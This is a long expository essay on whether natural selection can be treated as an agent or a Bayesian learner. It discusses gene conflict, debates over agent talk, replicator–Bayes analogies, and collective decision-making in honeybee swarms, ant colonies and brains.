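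Natural selection doesn't look ahead, but the organisms it produces often give something up in return for a later benefit. Some plants produce seeds that germinate at different times, so that some will survive whatever the weather. It is natural to describe such a plant as hedging its bets, because it may do less well in a good year than one whose seeds all sprout at once, but it doesn't lose everything in a bad one. The trait can spread because lineages that didn't spread their risk died out in earlier bad years.

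A lack of foresight doesn't rule out every kind of agency. On some accounts, a bacterium that swims towards food is an agent even though it doesn't plan. Selection could be an agent of this kind, but the prisoner's dilemma and the rock-paper-scissors cycle make it hard to identify a goal that selection pursues in the way the bacterium pursues food.

### Unity of purpose

Type 1 thinking has its own limits. Okasha allows us to treat an organism as an agent only if it has unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved "because of their contributions to a single overall goal", its fitness. He compares this with a condition on people, since in cases of multiple personality it becomes hard to say what the person wants, or whether there is a single person. A committee whose members can't agree has no opinion to report. Okasha also denies that a mating pair is like an agent, because the partners'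 interests only partly overlap.

Genes can undermine an organism's unity of purpose. In some flowering plants, a gene in the mitochondria (the structures that supply a cell with energy) stops the plant from making pollen. The plant may still grow stamens, the organs that produce pollen, so asking what the plant is trying to achieve gives contradictory answers. The conflict arises because plants inherit mitochondria only from the mother. Pollen doesn't carry the gene into the next generation, so the resources a plant uses to make pollen do nothing to spread the gene. Okasha therefore says that male sterility can be a goal of the mitochondrial genes but not of the plant. He means this metaphorically, since DNA is a fairly inert molecule and isn't literally an agent in any sense he recognises.

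Wilson discusses a more violent case, in which red fire ant workers (*Solenopsis invicta*) kill queens that carry two copies of one version of a gene called *Gp-9*. These workers carry one copy of each version and probably recognise the queens by smell. Queens with two copies of the other version don't survive anyway. The killings therefore favour the version that the victims lack over the version that killers and victims share. Biologists call this a green-beard effect, in which a gene gives its carriers a recognisable mark and also makes them treat others according to whether they have the mark.

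Wilson doubts that either case forces us to move from the organism to the gene. We could treat the worker ant as the agent, since she detects the queen and attacks her. We could also say that the plant tolerates male sterility, or has decided to put up with it. People have conflicting motives too, and we still regard them as agents except in extreme cases. If an agent needed complete unity of purpose, hardly any organism would qualify, because conflict between genes is so widespread. Wilson argues that if unity comes in degrees, it is much less clear when we should stop treating the organism as an agent and look at its genes instead.

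Okasha accepts that unity comes in degrees. He told Big Biology that biologists have found conflict within the genome in almost every group of organisms where they have looked for it, but he thinks such conflict must stay local, since too much would leave no organism. That doesn't tell us where to draw the line. A better way to choose between levels is to ask which description lets us predict more. Saying that the plant tolerates sterility fits the facts once we know them, but it wouldn't have led anyone to suspect the mitochondria. Asking which genes benefit does point to them, and it also suggests that a gene inherited through both parents is less likely to be the cause. For the fire ants, the two descriptions are closer in predictive power, and Wilson's doubts are more persuasive.

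Natural selection shows far less unity of purpose than any plant. In some plant species, mitochondrial genes stop pollen production and nuclear genes restore it, and selection has favoured both. Selection has also favoured cuckoo chicks that push their hosts' eggs out of the nest, and host birds that defend themselves against cuckoos. If a single agent were behind both, it would be working against itself. A person with mixed motives usually has some way, however flawed, of settling on one course of action, but selection has no comparable way to settle the conflict between cuckoo and host.

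### Is agent talk paranoia or a tool?

Godfrey-Smith distrusts agent talk even when it is about genes and organisms. In a 2009 book, he borrowed the phrase "Darwinian paranoia" from the writer Richard Francis to describe the tendency to see reasons, plots and strategies behind every evolutionary outcome. He argued that human minds are good at dealing with other people, so we find a story about someone's agenda more satisfying than a list of causes, and we find it hard to stop telling such stories once we start.

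Dennett answered Godfrey-Smith in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews of the book. He called the phrase a "brilliant propaganda stroke" that gets in the way of serious discussion. For Dennett, the peculiar power that worries Godfrey-Smith is just the power of the intentional stance. A molecular biologist who studies transposons, pieces of DNA that move around the genome, gains real insight by thinking of them as in an arms race with the elements that keep them in check. Dennett also pointed out that Godfrey-Smith uses such language himself, as in "dealing with" a problem and "reproductive interests". Above all, Dennett had expected the book to give many examples of agent talk misleading biologists, and he found none.

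Godfrey-Smith conceded that he hadn't given a full account of the good and bad results of agent talk, but he replied with a case in which he thinks it misleads. Some organisms carry a gene A and others a gene B, and each gene makes its carrier produce a chemical that helps its neighbours but lowers the carrier's own fitness. Having both genes is fatal. If A-carriers mostly live next to B-carriers, and organisms that produce nothing live next to one another, both genes can spread, even though help from A-carriers never reaches other A-carriers. Anyone who believed that altruism survives only when some selfish gene benefits from it would find no such gene and wrongly expect the altruism to die out. A defender could call A and B partners, but Godfrey-Smith thinks this adds nothing to the fact that their carriers live side by side.

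In *Agential thinking*, Veit (2021) set out to supply the missing examples. His main one comes from experiments with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. In a still beaker, mutants appear that make a kind of glue and form a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. Other mutants then arise that live in the mat without making glue. Biologists called them cheats because they multiply until the mat collapses. The biologist Paul Rainey and a colleague suggested that these cells could also save the group, because they can leave a doomed mat and found new ones, much as seeds do. When Rainey's team tested this, groups whose life cycle included the cheats reached a higher fitness than groups from which the team purged them. Veit suspects that the word "cheat" had made this simple idea harder to think of. He also describes a strain of another bacterium, *Myxococcus xanthus*, that could survive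 starvation only by exploiting cooperators, and that later mutated into a socially dominant type that could survive without them. Corina Tarnita, a biologist whose work Veit draws on, would replace "cooperators" and "cheats" with "producers" and "non-producers".

These examples are stronger evidence against using loaded words than against treating things as agents. Veit himself asks whether the mistake was to think of the cells as agents or only to describe them as cheats. A biologist who treated the whole mat as an agent and asked how it could leave offspring might have reached Rainey's idea sooner.

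Gardner defends talk of agents because it helps biologists make predictions. He argues that a biologist can't say a trait has an optimum without having some agent and goal in mind, because the optimum is whatever best serves that goal. The biologist needn't believe that the trait has reached the optimum. People also solve certain logical problems much more easily when the problems are about agents with goals. The agents can be fictional, Gardner argues, because all models contain fictions. Ecologists, for example, work with fractional numbers of rabbits. Veit accepts that thinking in terms of agents has often been useful, but he objects that its popularity doesn't prove its worth, because there is evidence that people find it very hard to resist. In a classic experiment, adults who watched an animation of two triangles and a circle attributed intentions to the shapes.

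Gardner's defence is persuasive for organisms, where a biologist can name the agent and its goal, derive a prediction and test it. It doesn't carry over to Mother Nature. A prediction that selection will raise average fitness fails in the prisoner's dilemma, and the safer prediction that the fastest-reproducing type will spread needs no agent. Type 2 thinking still has defenders, including the philosopher Hannah Rubin, and Dennett himself often writes about evolution this way.

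Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, agrees with Dennett that a purely physical description misses the real patterns in natural selection. But he points out that in the story about Mother Nature, her beliefs don't affect what she does, because she simply does what she "desires". By contrast, someone who wants tea will walk to the wrong cupboard if they are mistaken about where it is. For Mother Nature's beliefs to matter, something in an evolving population would have to represent the environment and be able to get it wrong. The most promising candidate is the population's mix of types, which some theorists compare to a set of hypotheses that changes with the evidence.

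## Does natural selection learn about its environment?

Theorists who compare a population's types to hypotheses start from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Each hypothesis *H<sub>i</sub>* begins with a probability, called its prior. Its likelihood is the probability that the evidence *E* would have turned up if the hypothesis were true. To get the revised probability, or posterior, we multiply the prior by the likelihood and divide by the total probability of the evidence:

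$$P(H_i\mid E)=P(H_i)\,\frac{P(E\mid H_i)}{P(E)}, \qquad P(E)=\sum_j P(H_j)\,P(E\mid H_j)$$

Bayes' rule has the same form as the replicator equation. The prior corresponds to a type's share of the population, the likelihood to its fitness, and the total probability of the evidence to the average fitness.

Suppose a bag contains many marbles, of which 10%, 20% and 30% are red under hypotheses A, B and C, respectively. We give the hypotheses priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then draw a red marble.

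| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of red | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.35 |

The total probability of drawing red is 0.17. The posteriors equal the new shares in the earlier example, where types A, B and C had fitnesses of 1, 2 and 3. The likelihoods are a tenth of those fitnesses because no probability can exceed 1, but this common factor cancels when we divide by the total probability. Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp (2025), in *Redefining Fitness*, therefore define a type's fitness as its likelihood times a scale factor common to all types. The scale factor affects how fast the population grows but not which types increase their share.

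If we put the marble back and keep drawing red ones, hypothesis C reaches 51% after the second draw and 97% after the tenth, just as type C did. If the second marble is not red, the likelihoods are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the posteriors become 0.33, 0.36 and 0.31. Mixed draws are like a varying environment, in which wet years favour some types and dry years favour others. After many draws, the hypothesis closest to the bag's true contents almost certainly has the highest posterior.

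### Which is the special case?

Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, and Harper (2010), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, independently noticed the match between Bayesian updating and the replicator equation. Shalizi studied what Bayesian updating does when every available hypothesis is wrong, and he found his results by thinking of hypotheses as competing replicators. He proved that, under certain conditions, probability concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth.

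Shalizi calls Bayesian updating an "extra simple case" of the replicator equation, because the likelihood of a hypothesis doesn't depend on how probable the other hypotheses are. Harper also treats Bayesian inference as the special case. So a process can follow the replicator equation without being Bayesian inference. For example, if three savings accounts grow at different rates, each account's share of the total follows the equation, but the accounts aren't learning. Iacovacci's *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) makes the same objection in general terms, arguing that the equation describes proportional growth and that many systems grow that way without inferring anything.

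### Where the match breaks down

A type's fitness can depend on the other types in the population. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a cooperator's fitness was 59% of a defector's when 90% of the population cooperated, but only 42% when 31% did. This is as if the evidence against a hypothesis became stronger because fewer people believed it. Akyıldız preserves the match with Bayesian updating by letting the likelihood depend on the whole population, which ordinary Bayesian likelihoods don't do.

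Harper shows that something like learning can still happen in these cases. Some populations, though not the rock-paper-scissors one, have a stable mix of types that they return to after a small disturbance. Under the continuous-time replicator equation, a population near such a mix gets steadily closer to it, and Harper compares the mix to the true distribution that a Bayesian approaches. But the stable mix depends on how the types affect one another, so a population that approaches it isn't simply learning about the outside world.

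Mutation also breaks the match. Akyıldız shows that the replicator equation with mutation corresponds to the prediction step in a hidden Markov model, a model used to estimate something unseen that keeps changing. When tracking a ship in fog by radar, for example, we first weigh the ship's possible positions by the latest signal, then spread the probabilities out because the ship may have moved. Selection corresponds to the weighing and mutation to the spreading. If 10% of each type's offspring in the earlier example mutate, half into each of the other two types, type C levels off at about 79% instead of approaching 100%.

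Akyıldız concludes that evolution is more like tracking than learning. In a tracking process, the influence of old signals decays exponentially under mild conditions, so the current estimate depends mostly on the recent environment. Whether that is a fault depends on the environment. If conditions changed to favour type A, a population with mutation would still have some A's, but one without it might have none.

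Real populations are also finite. Without mutation, type A's share in the example falls to about 0.004% after ten rounds, which is less than one individual in a population of 10,000. A Bayesian can revive a hypothesis with that probability if new evidence supports it, but an extinct type stays extinct. Chance can also make a worse type more common than a better one. Bettencourt and colleagues note that such chance changes limit how much information a small population can accumulate, and that the match is exact only for asexual types under pure selection.

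### More than a match of labels?

Even where natural selection matches Bayesian updating exactly, the match might not be useful. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change*, complained that the analogy then gave "little more than a match of labels". Relabelling fitness as likelihood adds no predictions to those of the replicator equation. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) later placed natural selection, Bayesian updating and many machine learning methods in a single mathematical framework. This does unify them, but a mathematical form reveals less about any one process as more processes share it.

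Bettencourt and colleagues, responding partly to this kind of complaint, argue that defining fitness as a likelihood makes it less circular. If the fittest type is just the one that reproduced most, then fitness can't explain why it did. On their definition, a type is fit because it carries a good statistical model of its environment. However, the circularity returns in their own example, where they calculate each type's likelihoods by rescaling its reproductive rewards in each environment. We would still have to find out how well a type reproduces before we could say what its model is.

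In that example, individuals perform one of two tasks, and each task suits one of two environments. An individual leaves 2 copies when its task suits the environment and 0.5 when it doesn't. Bettencourt and colleagues conclude that the shares of the two tasks come to mirror how often each environment occurs. This doesn't follow if each individual inherits one task. If the two types are plants suited to wet or dry years, and 70 years in a century are wet, then every wet year multiplies the ratio of wet-year plants to dry-year plants by 4, and every dry year divides it by 4. Over the century, the ratio grows by a factor of 4<sup>40</sup>, or about 10<sup>24</sup>. The wet-year plants take over, and the population no longer shows that 30% of years were dry. Shalizi describes the same effect, in which selection drives a population towards the highest long-run fitness and reduces its diversity.

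A third type of plant could do better by producing both kinds of seed. If five-sixths of its seeds suit wet years and one-sixth suit dry years, it leaves 1.75 copies in a wet year and 0.75 in a dry one. Over seven wet years and three dry ones, it multiplies about 21-fold, compared with 16-fold for the wet-year plant. The ratio of its wet-year fitness to its dry-year fitness is 7 to 3, the same as the ratio of wet years to dry ones. So selection can preserve a record of how often years are wet, but the record is in each plant's mixture of seeds, because the other types die out.

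Lloyd (2025), in *Thermodynamics + Natural Selection = Bayesian Inference*, also locates the model in the organism, and gives it a physical basis. An organism takes energy from part of its surroundings whose state varies. Whatever method it uses will work best for one particular set of probabilities *q*, which Lloyd calls its implicit model. If the true probabilities are *p*, the organism wastes an amount of energy proportional to the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

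$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The same quantity determines how quickly a wrong hypothesis loses probability in Bayesian updating. If organisms reproduce at rates proportional to the energy they convert into work, the shares of the models therefore change according to Bayes' rule. This answers Frank better than relabelling does, because it connects the likelihoods to something a physicist could measure separately from reproduction. But it depends on the assumption about reproduction rates, and many organisms fail to reproduce for reasons other than lack of energy.

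### Selection in groups as inference

Selection often acts on several levels at once, as when cells compete within a colony while colonies compete with one another. Czégel, Zachar and Szathmáry (2019), in *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning*, extend the match between selection and Bayesian inference to such cases by giving each hypothesis several parts. If 30% of all cells are type A cells in type X colonies, then the prior probability of "A and X" is 0.3. The likelihood of that hypothesis is the fitness of A cells in X colonies, and a colony's fitness is the average fitness of its cells.

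Czégel and colleagues use this framework to describe how new kinds of individual arise, as when single cells evolved into multicellular organisms. A statistician choosing between a simple model and a more complex one can compare their evidence, meaning how well each fits the data on average across its possible settings. A complex model with many badly fitting settings scores poorly, even if one fits perfectly. In the biological version, a model's evidence corresponds to the average fitness of the individuals. Czégel and colleagues argue that units combine into a larger one if doing so raises their average fitness.

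But as the prisoner's dilemma shows, a higher average isn't enough to make something evolve. A statistician can compare the two models and adopt the better one, but nothing in an evolving population makes this comparison, so the better arrangement spreads only if individuals or groups that adopt it out-reproduce the rest. Czégel and colleagues recognise that the members' interests must be aligned and kept aligned by something, but their model leaves open how a group acquires an identity of its own. It does clearly describe the end of the process, when the cells in a colony can no longer reproduce independently and a cell's fitness depends only on its colony. That is close to Gardner's condition for treating a group as an agent.

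### Mutations as experiments

Iacovacci thinks the Bayesian analogy fails because it leaves out mutation, and proposes instead that evolution is a process of causal inference. In a medical trial, researchers give a treatment to some patients and compare them with a control group. When an asexual organism produces a mutant offspring, the mutation is like the treatment and the parent is like the control, because parent and offspring are otherwise genetically the same. The effect of the mutation is the offspring's fitness minus the parent's, measured over the same period. Mutations such as single-letter changes in DNA happen roughly without regard to whether they will help, much as researchers assign patients to a treatment at random.

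From this, Iacovacci derives a formula for the change in average fitness:

$$\bar f' - \bar f \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\bar f} \;+\; \frac{1}{\bar f}\sum_i x_i f_i \tau_i$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* and *f<sub>i</sub>* are again the share and fitness of type *i*, and *τ<sub>i</sub>* is how much mutation changes the expected fitness of its offspring. The first term is the effect of selection from Fisher's theorem. With the mutation rates used above, *τ* is +0.15 for type A, 0 for B and −0.15 for C, since A's mutants are fitter than their parents and C's are less fit. In the first round, selection raises average fitness by 0.36 and mutation lowers it by about 0.01, so the average goes from 1.70 to 2.05. Harmful mutations become more common later, when most individuals are type C, and the two terms cancel once the average reaches about 2.72.

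The formula treats mutation as a cause with a measurable effect, which the Bayesian version of pure selection cannot do. It applies to asexual organisms in a static environment, and the exact version ignores chance and assumes that fitness doesn't depend on the mix of types. Iacovacci goes further and says that selection retains mutations whose effects are not negative, but this isn't always true even in the simple example. A mutation from A to B raises the offspring's fitness from 1 to 2, but after one round the population's average is 2.05, so selection now reduces B's share. Whether a type's share grows depends on its fitness relative to the average of the whole population, and the parent is only part of that population. A biologist could estimate a mutation's effect by comparing mutant offspring with their parents, but then the biologist would be drawing the inference from a natural experiment.

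### Adaptation without selection

*Natural Induction* (Buckley, Lewens and colleagues, 2024) simulates a system that improves with experience but contains no competing variants, which suggests that learning and selection are not the same thing. The system consists of weights connected by springs. After a disturbance, the springs pull the weights into a new resting position, but some springs usually remain stretched or squashed because no position relaxes them all. Finding the position with the least total strain is a hard problem, and an ordinary network of springs tends to get stuck in a mediocre solution.

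Real springs are slightly plastic, so a spring that stays stretched for a long time gradually becomes longer. In a network of 15 weights joined by springs, Buckley and colleagues let the springs adjust to one arbitrary resting position and then restarted the system from random positions. It returned to that resting position more than 98% of the time, so the springs had formed a kind of memory.

They then repeatedly disturbed a network of 300 weights, letting it settle after each disturbance. The springs adjusted a little to each resting position, which made that position and similar ones easier to reach next time. To check that the strain was not lower only because the springs had adjusted, Buckley and colleagues tested the positions against the original springs. Over time, the network settled into positions with less strain than any that the unadjusted network had found from the same starting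 points. In 8 of 10 runs, the result was more than three standard deviations better than the original average. A second set of simulations kept the springs that defined the problem fixed and added weaker, adjustable ones, with similar results.

The network can find positions it has never visited because its springs record relationships between the weights. Buckley and colleagues contrast this with a bed of clay, which takes an exact imprint of one object and loses it when someone presses another object into it. The springs and weights don't reproduce or replace one another. Arthur's broad definition allows a single system to undergo selection, but only if its features vary at random. These springs change length in whichever direction relieves the strain, so the example is hard to classify as selection even on that definition.

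The results come from simulations and depend on the timing of the shocks, which must be frequent enough to expose the network to many positions but rare enough for it to settle in between. The method also benefits from the fact that both the problems and the network consist of connections between pairs of weights, so patterns in one solution are a good guide to others. Still, the simulations show that improvement with experience is not by itself evidence of selection.

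### Does information amount to belief?

The make-up of a population carries information about its past. Someone who knew nothing about Mozambique's civil war could see that 50.9% of the surviving female elephants in Gorongosa had no tusks and infer that something had been killing the tusked ones. Tree rings carry information about past rainfall in the same way, but the tree doesn't use that information to regulate its growth, and we don't say that it has beliefs about rainfall. On List's definition of an agent, a state counts as a belief only if it represents how things are and helps guide what the system does.

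Measuring the information more precisely doesn't show what it means. By Frank's measure, the first round in the example with types A, B and C gains about 0.3 bits of information, which is also the rise in the average logarithm of fitness (to base 2). The figure would be the same whether the types differed in their tusks or in their resistance to a drug. Frank distinguishes the amount of information from its meaning, and says that to find the meaning we have to relate the information to something specific, such as the average value of a trait. In the elephants' case, a biologist makes that connection.

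The population's shares affect what happens next as well as recording what has happened. If hunters returned to Gorongosa, a herd with more tuskless females would lose fewer females to them. But the population isn't betting on its environment as a gambler would, because a gambler's beliefs are separate from their goals. Someone who thinks red is likely to win can bet on it to make money, or against it to lose on purpose. Even a thermostat's reading is separate from its setting, so turning the dial changes what it does at the same temperature. An evolving population has no such separation, because when type C spreads, its growth would have to count as both the change of belief and the action.

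A Bayesian statistician can also combine the predictions of all the hypotheses and act on the result. Shalizi points out that when every hypothesis is wrong, the combined prediction can have a smaller error than the hypotheses do on average, because their mistakes partly cancel. In a population of wet-year and dry-year plants, each plant grows as its own type does, and none acts on a forecast that combines the two types. That forecast exists only if an observer works it out.

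Beliefs can also be mistaken, and an agent can correct them. After the war, the herd's make-up suited a level of hunting that had ended, which one might call a mistake. The fall to 33% among newborn females was at most partly a correction of that mistake, because the way the trait is inherited would have lowered the figure even if the shooting had continued.

Representations are easier to find in the organisms that selection produces than in selection itself. An animal's memory of where to find water guides its search, and that memory can be wrong if the pool has dried up. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of model. In one, players use Bayes' rule to form beliefs about their opponents' strategies, those beliefs guide their moves, and selection acts on the players. In the other, the replicator equation itself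 serves as the Bayesian update, and the players have no beliefs that guide their moves.

The spring network is an intermediate case. The lengths of its springs record its past and affect how the weights move when it next settles, so the network uses the information it stores. But like the population, it has no goal that could change while the record stayed the same.

A population would come closer to having beliefs if its members responded to the population's mix, so that the shares in that mix guided behaviour instead of only summarising it. Ants and honeybees do something like this when they use a quorum response in moving to a new nest.

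## How do swarms, brains, markets and search algorithms choose, and how like evolution are they?

Honeybee swarms, brains, markets and evolutionary search algorithms all reach outcomes through competition among alternatives, and people have compared each of them with evolution. Lewontin's conditions only determine whether a process counts as evolution by natural selection. In his 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith proposed a graded test instead, in which a population can be more or less Darwinian. O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, explains the properties used in the test. The three that matter most here are how faithful copying is, how smoothly fitness varies as traits vary, and how far success depends on an individual's intrinsic traits.

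If copying is too inaccurate, improvements disappear faster than they build up, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Suppose one type leaves three copies per round while every other type leaves one, and each copy has 100 parts. With a 1% chance of error in each part, 37% of the copies are perfect, so each individual leaves 1.1 perfect copies on average and the type persists. With a 2% chance, only 13% are perfect, so each individual leaves 0.4 on average and the type dies out despite its threefold advantage.

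In the reviews by Dennett and colleagues, Dennett explains why the other two properties matter. If fitness jumps up and down with every small change in a trait, no path of small improvements leads to the best design, and the population gets stuck on a poor one. If success depends on circumstances rather than intrinsic traits, the population drifts. In O'Connor's example, limb length is an intrinsic trait and being struck by lightning is a circumstance. The cells of an animal's body score low on dependence on intrinsic traits. An egg cell may have many descendants in the animal's offspring while a liver cell has none, because of where each cell is rather than how good it is.

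O'Connor doubts that a single score can capture properties such as how smoothly fitness varies with traits. In one population, fitness might vary moderately smoothly across the whole range of traits, while in another it is flat across half the range and jagged across the rest. Both could get the same average score, although they would evolve very differently. Godfrey-Smith responds by scoring populations only as high, intermediate or low, which is precise enough to compare a beehive with a stock exchange.

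In the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith adds a distinction that separates these cases better than any of the scores. In biological evolution, successful variants spread by reproducing. In trial-and-error learning, a more central mechanism in the brain registers the good result and generates similar behaviour later, instead of the successful action itself producing more actions.

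### How honeybees choose a nest

In spring, several thousand worker bees leave their hive with the queen and hang in a cluster nearby. Over the next few days, several hundred of the oldest bees search for a new home. A scout that finds a promising cavity returns and performs a waggle dance, a repeated run whose direction and length indicate where the site is. Other scouts follow the dance, visit the site and may start dancing for it too. When the number of scouts at one site reaches a threshold, called a quorum, the scouts make a piping sound that prompts the other bees to warm up their flight muscles. The swarm then leaves for that site.

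Scouts also interrupt one another. Seeley, Visscher and colleagues filmed scouts butting their heads against dancers while giving a short vibration, called the stop signal (*Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, 2012). A single signal usually has no immediate effect, but a dancer that receives several becomes more likely to stop dancing.

Seeley and colleagues built a model of the whole process. For two sites, A and B, the rate equation for site A, in the form that *A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making* gives it, is:

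$$\frac{dx_A}{dt} = \gamma_A x_U - \alpha_A x_A + \rho_A x_A x_U - \sigma_B x_A x_B, \qquad x_U = 1 - x_A - x_B$$

Here *x<sub>A</sub>* and *x<sub>B</sub>* are the shares of scouts committed to each site, and *x<sub>U</sub>* is the uncommitted share. Each term on the right stands for something that bees do:

- *γ<sub>A</sub>x<sub>U</sub>*: uncommitted scouts discover site A on their own.
- *α<sub>A</sub>x<sub>A</sub>*: scouts committed to A lose interest in it, which the literature calls decay.
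- *ρ<sub>A</sub>x<sub>A</sub>x<sub>U</sub>*: scouts dancing for A recruit uncommitted ones, so recruitment is fastest when there are many of both.
- *σ<sub>B</sub>x<sub>A</sub>x<sub>B</sub>*: scouts committed to B give stop signals to dancers for A, who become uncommitted again.

The equation for site B is the same with the letters swapped. If the sites are equally good, so that the rates are the same for both, we can subtract one equation from the other. The discovery and stop-signal terms cancel, which leaves:

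$$\frac{d(x_A - x_B)}{dt} = (\rho x_U - \alpha)(x_A - x_B)$$

A small lead for one site grows only if enough of the bees are uncommitted for recruitment to outpace loss of interest. Stop signals take equal numbers of bees from both camps, but they keep the uncommitted share high, and the larger camp recruits more of those uncommitted bees.

In *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013) set the discovery and recruitment rates equal to a site's value, *v*, and the rate of losing interest equal to 1/*v*. If both sites have a value of 2 and there are no stop signals, each site ends up with 46% of the scouts, and 8% stay uncommitted. The recruitment rate times the uncommitted share, *ρx<sub>U</sub>*, is then 0.16. This is below the rate of losing interest, *α*, which is 0.5, so any lead shrinks and the swarm is deadlocked. If the stop-signal rate, *σ*,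 is 6, an even split leaves 32% uncommitted and *ρx<sub>U</sub>* is 0.64, so a chance lead grows until one site has 61% of the scouts and the other has 14%. If the quorum were half the scouts, only the swarm with stop signals would reach it.

The strength of stop signalling needed to break a deadlock between equal sites is:

$$\sigma^* = \frac{4v^3}{(v^2-1)^2}$$

This comes to 3.6 for sites of value 2 and 1.7 for sites of value 3. A swarm with *σ* at 3 would therefore choose at random between two good sites but stay undecided between two mediocre ones. Waiting can be useful because a better site may turn up. In simulations by Pais and colleagues, a swarm deadlocked between two poor sites switched to a third, better one as soon as scouts discovered it. But waiting also uses up the honey that the swarm's members carried from the old hive. Pais and colleagues suggest that bees could break a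 long deadlock by gradually signalling more, though nobody observed this in the swarms.

### The two-box experiment

In this model, equal sites would again produce a deadlock if scouts gave stop signals to every dancer they met, whichever site it was dancing for. An earlier model, in which scouts convert their opponents directly to their own site, also deadlocks if scouts lose interest at even a tiny rate.

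To find out which bees the signals target, Seeley and colleagues took two swarms, one at a time, to an island with no natural nesting cavities and gave each a choice of two identical boxes. They marked scouts at one box with pink paint and scouts at the other with yellow. Then they filmed the dancers and followed them with a microphone, noting which bee delivered each signal.

While the swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts marked at the other box and 24 from scouts marked at their own box. The difference was much larger than the numbers of marked scouts could explain. After the swarms had chosen and were preparing to leave, dancers received 185 signals from the other box's scouts and 210 from their own box's scouts. Stopping all the dances at that stage probably helps to gather the scouts in the cluster before the swarm flies.

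Two more swarms had only one box to consider. While they were choosing, 26% of their dancers received stop signals, compared with 66% in swarms with two boxes. During preparations for flight, the figures were 86% with one box and 77% with two. We would expect this pattern if the signals mainly suppress dancing for rival sites at first and end all dancing later.

The evidence that the signals stop the dances is less direct. In 109 dances on other swarms, 525 signals were bunched towards the end of the dances, even the long ones. If dances and signals had increased together over time only by coincidence, long dances should have drawn many signals halfway through. That is a good argument, but nobody blocked the signals to see what a swarm would do without them, so the claim that it would deadlock rests on the model. Nobody knows how a scout recognises a rival's dance either. Scouts may use smell,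 but they probably don't rely on paint marks, because they also signalled to unmarked bees.

Commitment to a site spreads through the swarm much as a type spreads through a population. If we leave out discovery, each site's group of supporters grows or shrinks in proportion to its size, as in the replicator equation. Copying is fairly faithful, since the dance leads recruits to the same site, and a site's quality affects how much support it gains, although an early discovery helps too. The swarm selects among sites but can't accumulate improvements to them, as evolution can, because a recruit can't come back with a slightly better version of the cavity she visited. The swarm can therefore do no better than the best site that some scout happened to find.

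### Colonies that are more consistent than their members

A swarm can choose the better of two sites even if no bee compares them. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* describes the same thing in foraging honeybees, which compare neither food sources nor the dances that advertise them. They keep returning to a good source for longer and recruit to it more energetically, so more bees end up there.

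Rock ants of the genus *Temnothorax* show that choosing as a group can have an advantage. People choosing between two options often change their preference when someone adds a decoy, a third option that is clearly worse than one of them. Economists count this change as irrational because the decoy gives no new reason to prefer either of the original options. Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, gave single ants and whole colonies a difficult choice between two nests. The single ants switched their preference depending on which decoy they had experienced, but the colonies did not.

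An earlier experiment had found colonies resistant to decoys. According to Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*, researchers offered 26 colonies two nests, which they chose about equally often. Adding a decoy that resembled one of the nests but was worse, for example by having an even brighter interior, made no difference. Sasaki and Pratt later tested isolated ants as well, and showed that the consistency came from the colony and not from unusually rational ants.

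The likely reason is that most ants in a colony never see all the nests, so they don't make the comparison that a decoy would distort. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* notes that a simple model reproduces the colonies' observed choices. In the model, an ant that visits a nest either accepts it and recruits others or rejects it and keeps searching. Groups can also average out random mistakes, but if every ant compared the nests and the decoy biased them all in the same direction, averaging would not remove the bias.

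But a group doesn't always choose better than an individual. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* reports that earlier experiments found colonies better than single ants at telling similar nests apart, but worse when the difference was obvious. This may be because recruitment amplifies any lead a nest has, including an early lead for the wrong one. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single giant cell that spreads as a network of tubes, also has no central controller. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* notes that the mould's preferences among foods change when extra options appear, a mistake that the ant colonies avoid.

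So consistency comes from particular rules of interaction, not from the absence of a central decider. This consistency makes a colony easier to treat as one chooser than selection in the rock-paper-scissors population, where every type eventually loses to another. As with bees, the process resembles evolution in that nests gain and lose supporters, but differs in that nests don't produce modified nests.

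### How brains choose an action

Seeley and colleagues looked for stop signals partly because of a theory about brains. In many models of how a monkey decides, for example, whether dots on a screen are drifting left or right, a separate group of neurons accumulates evidence for each answer. Each group suppresses the other, and its activity gradually fades, as scouts' interest does. The animal responds when one group's activity crosses a threshold. Seeley and colleagues found the same arrangement among the bees in a swarm.

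An animal also has to choose between very different actions, such as feeding and fleeing. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999, *The basal ganglia*) proposed that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, solve this problem. Many brain systems compete for the same muscles, and each sends the basal ganglia a signal whose strength reflects how urgent its action is. By default, the output of the basal ganglia holds all these systems back. The strongest signal frees its own system, while the others stay held back or are held back more strongly.

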